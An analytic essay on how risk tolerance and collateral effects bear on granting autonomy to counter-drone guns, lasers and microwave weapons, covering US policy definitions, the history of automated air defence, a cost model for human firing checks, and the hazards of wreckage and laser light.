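# How risk tolerance and collateral effects shape autonomy in weapon systems

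## Degrees of autonomy and directed energy weapons

Autonomy in a weapon system means that a machine performs some part of an attack without a human decision. The degree of autonomy can differ between parts. Suppose an air base has three weapons against drones: a rapid-fire gun, a high-energy laser and a high-power microwave weapon. Its radar picks up a small aircraft four kilometres away, heading for the runway. It may be an enemy drone with an explosive charge, a hobbyist's quadcopter, or one of the base's own drones returning with a broken radio. The base commander and the people who designed and approved the weapons must decide well in advance which steps the machines may take alone and which need a human decision.

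Malcolm Davis writes in *Light speed weapons?*, a paper from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that large numbers of unidentified drones flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to nuclear-capable B-52H bombers, in early March 2026.

Directed energy weapons, such as lasers and microwave weapons, damage or disrupt a target with a beam of energy, while kinetic weapons, such as guns and missiles, do their damage by impact, blast or fragments. Directed energy weapons usually endanger fewer bystanders. Whether this justifies letting them engage with less human checking depends on which mistakes the checking prevents. Most public documents on the subject are American, and most deal with defence against drones, but *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that 31 countries are developing such weapons, based on a 2021 Air Force report.

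### The steps of an engagement

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes an attack as a sequence of actions that the military calls the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the kill chain. Its steps are the engagement functions: detect, track, identify, select, fire, and assess the result.

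At the base, detection and tracking are the easiest tasks to automate. A computer separates moving objects from clutter in the radar returns, joins successive returns into a path and turns a camera towards the object. People do this slowly and badly, and a false alarm about a large bird takes up only a few seconds of their attention. Identification is harder to automate, and an error in it affects every later step. Software can compare the object's size, speed, shape and radio signals with a library of known drones, while a person can look at the camera picture or telephone the control tower to ask whether a friendly drone is overdue.

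Selection means deciding which object to attack. Firing includes choosing when to shoot, which a computer may judge better than a person if a drone is about to pass behind a hangar. Assessment determines whether the weapon stops or shoots again, so a machine that mistakes a falling drone for a flying one will keep shooting.

The base can divide the six functions between people and the machine. It could let the computer detect and track an object and propose an identity, require an operator to select the target, and then let the computer time the shot. It could also change this division by the hour, allowing more automation during a mass attack than in a quiet period with civilian aircraft nearby. "How autonomous is the laser?" is therefore a poor question, since the laser may perform only the last two or three functions while a radar and a separate computer perform the others. *Defining Autonomy*,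 a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), goes further, arguing that the Pentagon should treat the kill chain itself as a weapon system.

### Three categories of weapon system

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which distinguishes systems by whether an operator or the system itself selects the targets. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

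The semi-autonomous category allows more automation than its name suggests. The department lets such a system find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the munition at the end of its flight. The operator must choose the target but need not pull the trigger at the instant of firing. A homing missile that locks on after launch can also qualify if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on.

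Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous therefore depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The department's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks; a general class of target or a particular model of aircraft does not count. If an operator at the base marks five drones approaching from the north, the operator has selected a group, and the laser that attacks those five is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead instructs the laser to attack any drone of a given model, the operator has not selected a specific target group, and the laser is an autonomous weapon system even if its hardware and software are identical.

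The classification affects whether a weapon needs a senior review, which is a high-level Pentagon approval before development and again before fielding. Some autonomous weapon systems need this review, while certain defensive and non-lethal uses are exempt. The classification does not determine whether a weapon is permissible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems, contrary to news reports. The directive generally requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapons use force. Under the directive, what is appropriate depends on the case.

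People also use looser terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous systems, "human on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" to full autonomy. These labels are handy but do not fit the categories exactly. For Work, "in the loop" describes a system that completes a task and then waits for a person before continuing. A homing missile does not wait for anyone in its last seconds of flight, yet it is semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target. The directive, as Work also notes, requires neither an in-the-loop nor an on-the-loop arrangement.

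Official usage adds to the confusion. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revised US targeting doctrine contrasts present "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is hard to reconcile with defensive guns that have autonomously selected and struck targets for decades, unless "AI" excludes older automation. It is safer to ask which function the person performs and whether the weapon can fire before the person has acted. A confirmation required before firing is a human check, while a chance to interrupt is supervision, which protects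 nobody if the operator has no time to intervene.

These definitions may change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and no updated text appears to be public. The Just Security commentary *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely conflate the existing categories and calls for tighter wording within the current framework.

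### Automated air defence since the 1950s

This kind of automation came early to air defence because attackers came fast and in large numbers. According to Work, the first impetus was the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and the second was the prospect of atomic bombers over American cities. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, began to direct the air defence of the continental United States in the late 1950s. It automatically tracked aircraft reported by radars around the edge of the country and showed operators which defences were within range to intercept them. The operators then ordered the attack. Later, SAGE could also send updates directly to interceptors and missile batteries. In 1956, the US Navy started work on a similar but smaller system, the Naval Tactical Data System, to control the air defence of a group of ships.

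In the first generation, the computer tracked and advised, and people selected. Anti-ship missiles led to the next step because they can leave a crew only seconds between first sight and impact. The U.S. Navy tested the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, and production began the following year, according to the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*. Phalanx combined in one mount the jobs that separate systems had usually done, from search and threat evaluation through firing to the decision to cease fire. The Navy still describes it as the only deployed close-in weapon that can perform all of these jobs autonomously.

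In the 1980s, the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis combat system made the same thing possible at longer ranges, with an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle. Both can return quickly to human control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

Two weapons from outside air defence show that more autonomy was possible than the US military chose to use. CAPTOR, which the Navy fielded in 1979, was a deep-water mine that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo at hostile ones without human supervision. Work judges the risk of a mistaken attack to have been extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships, civilians had nothing at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines lay. Directive 3000.09 does not cover mines, so it would not apply to CAPTOR today. LOCAAS, a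 small aerial weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War, was designed to hunt for missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its target library. It could search 62 square miles at its maximum distance of 70 miles, or a larger area closer to its launch point, where it would have more fuel left. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. Work tells this history partly to show that the department has been careful, and his selection of cases suits that purpose. The comparison is still informative, since both weapons chose their own targets and the military treated them differently because of what else might have been in the search area.

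### How a laser and a microwave weapon stop a drone

A high-energy laser aims a very narrow beam, usually of infrared or visible light, at one spot on a drone, where the surface absorbs the light and melts. GAO puts the lower limit for this class at one kilowatt, 200,000 times the output of a typical laser pointer. The US Army's vehicle-mounted version is in the 50-kilowatt class, according to Army Recognition's trade-press report *U.S. Army Accelerates Laser and Microwave Weapons to Defeat Mass Drone Attacks*. The beam blinds a drone if aimed at its camera and can destroy it if aimed at its battery or fuel tank. Most of these lasers fire continuously, so the beam has to stay on the same part of a moving aircraft for the whole dwell time, which depends on power, distance, material and weather. The Australian manufacturer EOS says it designed its Apollo laser to disable more than 20 drones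 a minute, which would allow under three seconds for each, including the swing to the next one. That is the company's own figure, and "disable" may include blinding. In three seconds a 50-kilowatt beam carries 150 kilojoules, but it loses some of that energy in the air. Fog, rain and smoke scatter the light, and the beam also heats the air along its path, which weakens it further. A laser needs a clear line of sight and can engage only one drone at a time.

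A high-power microwave weapon attacks a drone's electronics rather than its airframe. David Stoudt, an adviser at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, describes the mechanism in *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Era Faces a Growing Threat*, an opinion article in Scientific American. Most such weapons now in development emit pulses of very high peak power that typically last less than a millionth of a second. At 100 megawatts, the level that GAO gives for this class, a one-microsecond pulse contains only 100 joules, far too little to melt a drone. The pulse does its damage by inducing voltages in the circuits. The energy can enter by the "front door", through an antenna built to receive radio waves, or by the "back door", through seams and unshielded wires. A modest surge upsets the drone's computer, and a larger one causes sparks inside the chips and burns them out. Either effect can outlast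 the pulse, and the drone falls. Because the beam is wide, one weapon can bring down several drones together, though usually at shorter range than a laser. The wide beam also affects all electronics within its reach, including friendly systems, as GAO warns.

A supervising operator who notices a mistake may be able to switch off a laser before it burns through its target, but nobody can interrupt a microwave pulse.

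Most of the evidence about high-energy lasers and microwave weapons comes from trials. GAO found that US laser prototypes had shot down drones in live-fire demonstrations, but that the military was struggling to turn prototypes into regular programmes. Israel reportedly used its Iron Beam laser against Hezbollah in 2025, and Britain plans to bring its DragonFire laser into service in 2027. As of late March 2026, Davis had found no formal confirmation that anyone had used a high-energy laser or a microwave weapon in the war with Iran. Claims about how these weapons affect bystanders therefore rest more on physics and testing than on combat.

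### Two kinds of harm

The base can do harm in two ways. A wrong engagement is an attack on something the base should have left alone, such as the hobbyist's quadcopter or its own returning drone, and it starts with a failure to identify or select the target correctly. Collateral effects are unintended harm to people, objects or systems other than the target, as when a gun fires at the right drone and its stray rounds land in a village beyond the fence. These effects depend mainly on the weapon and on what lies around and behind the target.

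Errors in choosing a target and errors in hitting it can occur independently. In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 civilians on board. The weapon hit the aircraft the crew had aimed at. In the American bombing of Germany during the Second World War, the problem was inaccuracy. According to Work, half of the bombs landed more than 3,300 feet from the aiming point, so attacking even a perfectly chosen factory caused destruction across the surrounding district.

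The US directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for both force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack and collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The single term suits a policy meant to prevent both, but it obscures a difference that is central to the case for directed energy. Replacing the gun with a laser removes the stray rounds but does not help the base tell its own drone from an enemy's, so even a precise laser could still attack the wrong aircraft.

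Collateral losses and wrong engagements are not perfectly separate. A friendly drone downed by a microwave beam is a collateral loss if the beam was aimed at an enemy drone beside it, but a wrong engagement if the software selected the friendly drone as the target. The choice of weapon can also reduce the harm from a wrong engagement, since some microwave effects are reversible and a blinded camera may recover. But this helps only at lower settings, and a drone that loses its flight computer at a hundred metres will probably be destroyed when it hits the ground.

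A weapon with fewer collateral effects can still be fired at the wrong target. Work cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human operators made most of those misidentifications. The figure comes from a ground war in which the targets were often people, so it should not be assumed to hold for drones above an air base. It suggests, though, that wrong engagements can matter as much as collateral effects, and that a human check catches only some of them.

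No setting of the machine eliminates wrong engagements or collateral effects. The Department of Defense acknowledges this in its glossary, where minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and does not mean never engaging. Risk tolerance is the probability and severity of harm that a responsible authority will accept for a given military benefit. The commander at the base has to set it for both wrong engagements and collateral effects, weighing each against the damage that an armed drone will do if the weapons engage too late.

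## When a human check costs more than it saves

The base commander's trade-off can be written as a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching object is hostile, and *L* the loss if a hostile object gets through. Let *M* be the harm to a wrongly chosen target, such as the hobbyist's quadcopter, and *s* the collateral effects of any shot, whether or not the object is hostile. Assume for now that a shot always works.

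### The firing threshold

If the weapon holds fire, the expected loss is *pL*. If it fires, the collateral effects *s* are certain and the harm *M* follows with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is *s* + (1 − *p*)*M*. Firing is better when *s* + (1 − *p*)*M* is smaller than *pL*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*M* + *s*)/(*M* + *L*).

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose the loss from a hostile drone is *L* = 100 and the harm from shooting down a hobby drone is *M* = 50. Suppose also that *s* = 40 for the gun, because its stray rounds may land in the village, and *s* = 5 for the laser. The gun should fire only if the probability that the object is hostile exceeds 90/150, or 0.60. The laser's threshold is 55/150, or 0.37, so the base may sometimes fire it at an object that is more likely to be harmless than hostile.

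Now suppose the object might be a crewed aircraft, with *M* = 2,000. The thresholds become 0.97 for the gun and 0.95 for the laser. Cutting *s* by 35 lowers the threshold by 35/(*M* + *L*), which is 0.23 in the hobby-drone case but less than 0.02 here, so using the gentler weapon makes little difference to the threshold. An operator is also unlikely to be able to tell a 95% case from a 97% case. Sheridan and Nadler (2006) note in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* that decision makers estimate proportions fairly well unless the probability is close to 0 or 1.

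If a shot works with probability *k* and does the target no harm when it fails, then *s* in the threshold becomes *s*/*k*, the collateral effects per successful shot. If fog cuts a laser's success rate to one in four, its *s*/*k* is 20 and its threshold rises from 0.37 to 0.47.

### What the check saves and what it costs

So far the decision has depended only on the machine's estimate. Suppose the software flags some objects as hostile, of which *H* are hostile and *F* are false alarms. The base must either fire at all of them immediately or have an operator confirm each one first. The operator catches a share *c* of the false alarms, but the delay lets a share *d* of the hostile objects through.

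Each false alarm the operator catches saves *M* + *s*, because the weapon neither hits the wrong target nor causes any side effects. Each hostile object that slips through costs *L* but spares the base the side effects of a shot, for a net cost of *L* − *s*. The human check pays when

*cF*(*M* + *s*) > *dH*(*L* − *s*).

A lower *s* weakens the case for the check on both sides of this inequality, because it reduces the benefit of catching a false alarm and increases the loss from a missed chance to fire.

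If *F* = 2, *H* = 20, *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1 (again, invented values), the operator on average catches 1.6 false alarms and lets two hostile drones through.

| Possible wrong target | Weapon | Fire if *p* exceeds | Check saves | Check costs | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby drone | Gun | 0.60 | 144 | 120 | Keep the check |
| Hobby drone | Laser | 0.37 | 88 | 190 | Drop the check |
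| Crewed aircraft | Gun | 0.97 | 3,264 | 120 | Keep the check |
| Crewed aircraft | Laser | 0.95 | 3,208 | 190 | Keep the check |

For hobby drones, replacing the gun with the laser is enough to make the human check no longer worthwhile. This is the strongest argument for giving directed energy weapons more autonomy, but it depends on every false alarm being a hobby drone. With the laser, the check breaks even when the average harm from a wrong engagement is about 114. If most false alarms are hobby drones worth 50 and the rest are crewed aircraft worth 2,000, the average reaches 114 when about one false alarm in 30 is a crewed aircraft.

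Wrongly dropping the check does far more harm than wrongly keeping it. Keeping it when only hobby drones are nearby adds 102 to the base's losses, which are 190 with the check and 88 without it. Dropping it when the false alarms are crewed aircraft adds 3,018. A commander who wants to let the laser fire unchecked would therefore gain more by closing the airspace to crewed aircraft, or by making the weapon unable to fire at anything larger than a small drone, than by reducing *s* further.

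### The same calculation in human-factors research

Engineers faced this kind of choice in cockpits and control rooms long before truck-mounted lasers existed. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed an expected-value test for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. The test requires the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm for each, the benefits of right decisions and the losses from wrong ones, and the prior probability that a failure has occurred. The expected loss for each is the probability of each error, weighted by how often the situation arises and by the loss the error causes. The job goes to whichever has the better expected value.

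Sheridan and Parasuraman compare a person with a machine, while the base compares a machine alone with a machine followed by a person. The arithmetic carries over because adding the operator only changes the two error rates. The operator cuts the rate of wrong engagements by the share *c* and turns a share *d* of the hostile drones into misses. Their list of inputs also shows why comparing how accurately the operator and the software identify drones is not enough to decide whether to use the check. Suppose that in a quieter week the software flags ten harmless drones and five hostile ones. With the same laser, the same operator and only hobby drones at risk, the check now saves 440 and costs about 48, so the base should bring it back.

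*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses real court decisions to compare judges with a risk-assessment tool. It tries a range of values for how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, and tests at each one whether the data favour the judge, favour the tool or are inconclusive. Judges did better than the tool alone when a false positive was treated as about as bad as a false negative, or worse. We can't infer anything about air defence from that threshold, but the method suits the base well, because a commander may find it easier to say whether a wrong engagement is worse than some break-even value than to put a number on it.

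### How much the operator adds

The formula treats *c* as a fixed quality of the operator, but *c* also depends on how good the machine is and on the payoffs that guide each of them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, model a weapon that detects and classifies objects automatically and a person who can approve or stop each engagement. They describe the payoffs by the gain from a right decision over a wrong one when the object is not a target, divided by the same gain when it is. In the base's notation, this ratio is (*M* + *s*)/(*L* − *s*). It is 1.5 for the gun and 0.58 for the laser when only hobby drones are at risk, and 21 for the laser when crewed aircraft are. With the raid numbers, the check is worthwhile whenever the ratio is above 1.25.

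Douer and Meyer then ask how much the person contributes to the outcome. They measure this as the share of the uncertainty about whether the weapon fires that remains once the machine's classification is known. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the share is zero. The share depends mainly on the sensitivity of the person and the machine, meaning how well each can tell targets from non-targets. It falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. A rational operator should defer this much, since overruling a much better classifier would usually make things worse.

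*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives a later example, unrelated to weapons, in which a sensor reports that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The sensor is so reliable that, when the operator agrees with it, inspecting has an expected cost of almost 750 shekels, while cleaning without inspecting has an expected cost of well under one shekel. Cleaning without inspecting is still cheaper when the operator suspects that the sensor is wrong, so the best policy for the operator, who is formally in charge, is to approve the cleaning every time.

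A human check of that kind would have a *c* of zero, leaving the base with the delay and no benefit. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, can reduce *c* even when the operator has something useful to add.

Douer and Meyer also find an exception that applies to the crewed-aircraft problem. If the person and the machine's designers weigh the outcomes very differently, a rational person relies less on the machine even when it is the better classifier. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the human share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% once the two firing criteria differ by a factor of more than ten. Suppose the designers tuned the laser for a sky full of hobby drones, while the operator is thinking of an airliner. Their payoff ratios, 0.58 and 21, differ by a factor of about 36, so the operator will stop many shots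 that the software recommends. Whether those interventions are useful depends on whether the operator or the designers are right about what is in the sky.

A high *c* does not show that a check is good, either. An operator who vetoes every shot catches every mistaken shot but also lets every hostile drone through. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models people and automatic checkers searching for errors, holds the checkers' false-alarm rate fixed because otherwise rejecting everything would count as perfect detection. An acceptance test that reports only how many mistakes the operators caught therefore gives little evidence of whether the check is worth having.

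### Asking only about the doubtful cases

If the software gives a usable probability *p* for each object, the base can ask the operator about only the uncertain ones. For the laser with only hobby drones at risk, and with *c* and *d* as before, the base loses least by holding fire below 0.11, asking the operator between 0.11 and 0.82, and firing without asking above 0.82. For the gun, the range in which to ask runs from 0.25 to 0.92. If the possible mistake is a crewed aircraft, the laser should hold fire below 0.82 and fire without asking only above 0.99. The raid in the table, with 20 hostile objects among 22, has an average *p* of 0.91. That is above the laser's upper limit for hobby drones and just below the gun's, which is why checking every object was worthwhile for the gun but not for the laser.

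This arrangement consults the operator when an answer is most likely to change the decision, and it keeps the queue short. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) works out which yes-or-no decisions a machine should pass to a person when each referral carries a penalty and the person's performance depends on how many arrive. In such a model, the operator's error rates depend on the batch size as well as on the operator. A value of *c* = 0.8 measured on single drones would therefore probably be too high for a swarm that requires twenty confirmations at once.

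Whether a human check is worthwhile also depends on how much time the operator has. With the laser and hobby drones, the check is worthwhile only if delay lets through fewer than 4.6% of the hostile drones. A drone four kilometres away that flies at 40 metres a second takes 100 seconds to reach the base, so an operator who needs ten seconds can confirm nearly every shot in time. If the drone is only 400 metres away, the check takes up all ten seconds that remain.

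Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a similar result for a pilot whose engine appears to fail during the take-off run. The rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, V1, and to continue if it is above. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and start braking, and the alert may be false. By comparing expected losses after an alert, Inagaki showed that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, the choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki and colleagues also found that giving the pilot a clearer display, while still leaving every decision to the pilot, led to less accurate decisions than shifting authority did.

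By the same logic, the base could require confirmation of distant drones and let the laser fire by itself at close ones. For crewed aircraft, though, a lack of time does not justify automatic fire. Using the numbers in the table, firing at everything flagged produces an expected loss of 4,110, compared with 2,000 for holding fire and 1,092 for a human check. If no one has time to check, the base should hold fire and accept the hits. A commander might reasonably object that *L* = 100 is too low if the drones are heading for a barracks.

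### Unknown probabilities and shared errors

All of this assumes that the base knows its error rates. Two false alarms among 22 flagged objects give an observed rate of 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29%. The rate of rare, severe mistakes is even harder to estimate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one false alarm in 30 is a crewed aircraft, the base would need to see about 90 consecutive false alarms, none of them involving a crewed aircraft. At two false alarms per raid, that would take 45 raids, and the enemy would have to send the same drones in the same way each time.

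The rates may also change over time. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which the reliability of a decision aid dropped by up to ten percentage points without warning. The 60 participants were more likely to report a failure when the drop was larger and when they had watched for longer. When the drop was small, they were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90% reliability than at 75%. If a good targeting aid becomes slightly worse, the change may therefore go unnoticed for some time, and an estimate of *F* from last year's trials will be too low.

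A person may add little to a check while the automatic checker works but a great deal when it fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models the precision of a check as the sum of baseline evidence, a human contribution and an automatic contribution that can drop out. In an invented example, the baseline is 1, the human contribution is 2, the automatic contribution is 8, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the error has size 1. Adding the person cuts the share of errors missed from 9% to 5% while the automatic checker works, and from 74% to 47% when it is down. A commander who judges the human check only by its results while the automatic checker works will therefore undervalue it.

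That model can add up its evidence because the sources are independent. Douer and Meyer make a similar assumption, with the example of a machine that uses electromagnetic signatures while the person uses optical ones. Many operators instead look at a screen that the machine has already filled in. If a damaged friendly drone sends no identification signal and the display shows it as a red hostile symbol, an operator who "confirms" the symbol is relying on the same missing signal. On the numbers in the table, the gun's check is no longer worthwhile if *c* falls from 0.80 to below 0.67. With the laser and crewed aircraft, a check is better than firing at everything even if *c* is only 0.05, but it is better than holding fire only if *c* exceeds 0.57. A telephone call to the control tower may raise *c* more than a better screen would, because controllers there have information that the radar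 doesn't provide.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treat the person and the machine as two noisy, partially correlated channels. Designers usually choose the alarm setting that gives the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods show that the pair can perform much better if designers instead adjust the setting to the operator's workload. If the base adds an operator to a targeting computer that was tuned to work alone, it therefore cannot expect the trial figures to hold.

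Errors can also be correlated from one drone to the next. If a software update makes the laser misread one popular model of quadcopter, it will misread every drone of that model. A system that makes no mistakes in 19 raids and 40 in the twentieth has the same average as one that makes two in every raid. An expected-value calculation ranks them equally, but few commanders would. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and an authority that cares most about the worst day would put extra value on a person who can notice the second identical mistake and switch the weapon off before the fortieth. The expression *cF*(*M* + *s*) leaves out that benefit because it counts each catch separately.

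### Harms that resist a common scale

The calculation also requires *L*, *M* and *s* to be in the same unit. Setting a crewed aircraft at 2,000 and a hostile drone at 100 implies that shooting down one such aircraft is as bad as letting 20 drones through. Some people would dispute that ratio, and others would object to setting one at all. Even if everyone accepted the ratio, the base would bear most of *L*, while outsiders who gain nothing from the shot would bear most of *M* and *s*.

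*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) derives weights for force protection and proportionality and combines them into one expected utility, which can then rank scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. In its synthetic example, a classifier picks out armoured vehicles with 85% precision, so 15 of every 100 vehicles it flags are something else. The method could run inside the weapon, which would simulate scenarios, derive the weights and decide whether to fire. Derived weights are consistent, but somebody still has to make the harder judgement that this much protection is worth that much harm to outsiders. If the weapon derives the weights during an engagement, nobody has the chance to reject them. Proportionality in the law of war is also a commander's judgement, with no fixed ratio.

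This objection weakens the totals more than the break-even figures. On a scale where the damage from one drone is 100, a commander can doubt that wrongly downing a crewed aircraft rates 2,000 and still accept that it rates above the break-even figure of 114. Few people would put the harm that high if only hobby drones could be shot down by mistake. The arithmetic is least useful for cases in between, such as a friendly surveillance drone that a patrol depends on.

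### More frequent firing

A weapon with smaller collateral effects per shot (*s*) can still do as much total harm if people fire it more often. Twenty gun shots at *s* = 40 cause collateral effects of 800, and so do 160 laser shots at *s* = 5, because firing eight times as often cancels the eightfold fall in *s*.

Some increase in shots follows from the firing threshold, because the laser may engage objects that the gun should leave alone. Suppose the 140 additional shots all go to objects with *p* = 0.4. They stop 56 hostile drones, which saves 5,600. They also bring down 84 harmless ones, a loss of 4,200, and add side effects of 700. The total improves by 700, but outsiders lose 84 drones that the gun would have left alone. If the true probability is 0.35, the same shots worsen the total by 350.

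Police forces have some experience of adding a gentler weapon. In March 2010 the Chicago police began issuing Tasers to patrol officers, after largely restricting them to sergeants and field training officers. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compares changes among the patrol officers with changes among colleagues who already carried Tasers. It separates injuries per incident from the number of incidents, as the formula separates *s* from the number of shots. Ba and Grogger suggest that force could rise because an officer may find a Taser easier to use than any alternative, including talking, which takes time. Similarly, personnel at a base who would once have sent someone to look at a stray quadcopter may find it easier to burn it down.

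Taser use in Chicago rose sharply, fell after new training in 2012 and settled at about twice the earlier rate. Injuries to police fell, but Ba and Grogger found no effect on the number of civilian injuries and no evidence that officers used firearms less. This is evidence that a new weapon may add to the old ones without replacing them. It is weaker evidence that more frequent use can cancel the benefit of a gentler weapon, because civilian injuries per incident did not fall either. Ba and Grogger also cite earlier figures from the Washington State Patrol, where incidents involving force rose from 269 in the year before Tasers to 469 in the year after, though they note that many other things could explain such a rise.

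A Cambridge study of London police, reported in *Carrying Tasers increases police use of force, study finds* (2018), found 48% more use of force on shifts when officers visibly carried Tasers, although they fired them only twice in the year. The researchers suggest that the sight of a weapon provokes aggression, a mechanism with no obvious counterpart in a drone.

None of these increases comes near a factor of eight. If the base fired twice as often after replacing the gun with the laser, total collateral effects would still fall by three-quarters. Wrong engagements are more likely to cancel that reduction, because switching to the laser does not reduce *M*. At a constant error rate, twice as many shots bring down twice as many friendly and civilian aircraft.

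## Side effects of guns, missiles, lasers and microwaves

The base's calculation used invented values for the side effects *s*, 40 for the gun and 5 for the laser. For real weapons, the difference in side effects depends on where they cause harm. A gun endangers people along its line of fire, where missed rounds come down. A laser can injure eyes far behind the drone, and any weapon that brings down a drone may hurt whoever is underneath.

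### Missed rounds, failed interceptors and falling wreckage

The Phalanx gun can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, so a two-second burst puts 150 shells in the air. Most of them miss even if the burst destroys its target, and they can travel several kilometres in the direction the gun was pointing. The land-based version fires shells that self-destruct in flight if they hit nothing, so fragments fall instead of live shells. If one fuze in a hundred failed (an invented rate), each burst would still drop one or two live shells, possibly on a village below.

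A missile battery fires far fewer shots than a gun, but a missile that goes astray is heavy, carries a warhead and can fly a long way. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. NATO and Polish leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile fired against a Russian attack. Even a successful interception drops pieces of both the interceptor and the target.

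Lasers and microwave weapons leave no spent rounds, but they leave wreckage. Ignoring air resistance, a drone disabled 300 metres up while flying at 40 metres a second falls for about eight seconds and lands about 300 metres further on. Air resistance shortens that distance, while a drone that can still glide may go much further. The wreckage may also be more dangerous than what a gun leaves. A laser can burn through a wing and leave the explosive charge intact, and a microwave pulse that stops the flight computer brings down the aircraft in one piece, with its battery and payload.

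Wreckage therefore stays in *s* whichever weapon the base uses, and the base can reduce the harm only by choosing where the drone comes down. A weapon with a range of three kilometres brings the drone down near the base, while one with a range of 20 kilometres can bring it down on other people's land. The shorter range is an advantage if the land around the base is empty, but a drawback if a town borders the base.

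### Laser light beyond the drone

A laser beam that misses its target keeps going, unlike a shell, which falls to the ground. In AeroVironment's *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026), Aaron Westman, an engineer at a company that makes laser weapons, compares the beam to an hourglass because it narrows to a focus at the target and then spreads out again. A few hundred metres past the focus, its intensity has dropped roughly tenfold. Westman concludes that this greatly limits the risk to aircraft far beyond the target.

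That is plausible for burning, but eyes are much easier to damage than aluminium. Suppose a 30-centimetre telescope focuses a 50-kilowatt laser on a five-centimetre spot one kilometre away. The spot receives about 25 megawatts per square metre. About 500 metres past the focus, the intensity has fallen to a tenth of that, which agrees with Westman's description. Ten kilometres past the focus, it is at most seven kilowatts per square metre, about seven times strong sunlight, and would be unlikely to harm an airframe.

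International guidelines, however, limit the eye's exposure to this near-infrared light to about 50 watts per square metre over ten seconds. The intensity 500 metres past the focus is still some 50,000 times that limit. The beam would remain hazardous to unprotected eyes for roughly 30 kilometres near the ground in clear air and for about 100 kilometres straight up. These distances are rough calculations for an assumed beam, and Westman gives no measured ones. A beam that sweeps across someone's face exposes the eye for only a fraction of a second, and the limits for such short exposures are higher. But the light is invisible, so nobody would blink or look away.

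A laser can also blind optical sensors from much further away than it can destroy a target. According to ASPI, the manufacturer of the Apollo laser says it can destroy drones at up to three kilometres and disable optical sensors at up to 15. The longer range is for cameras, but the eye also focuses incoming light onto a small, sensitive surface.

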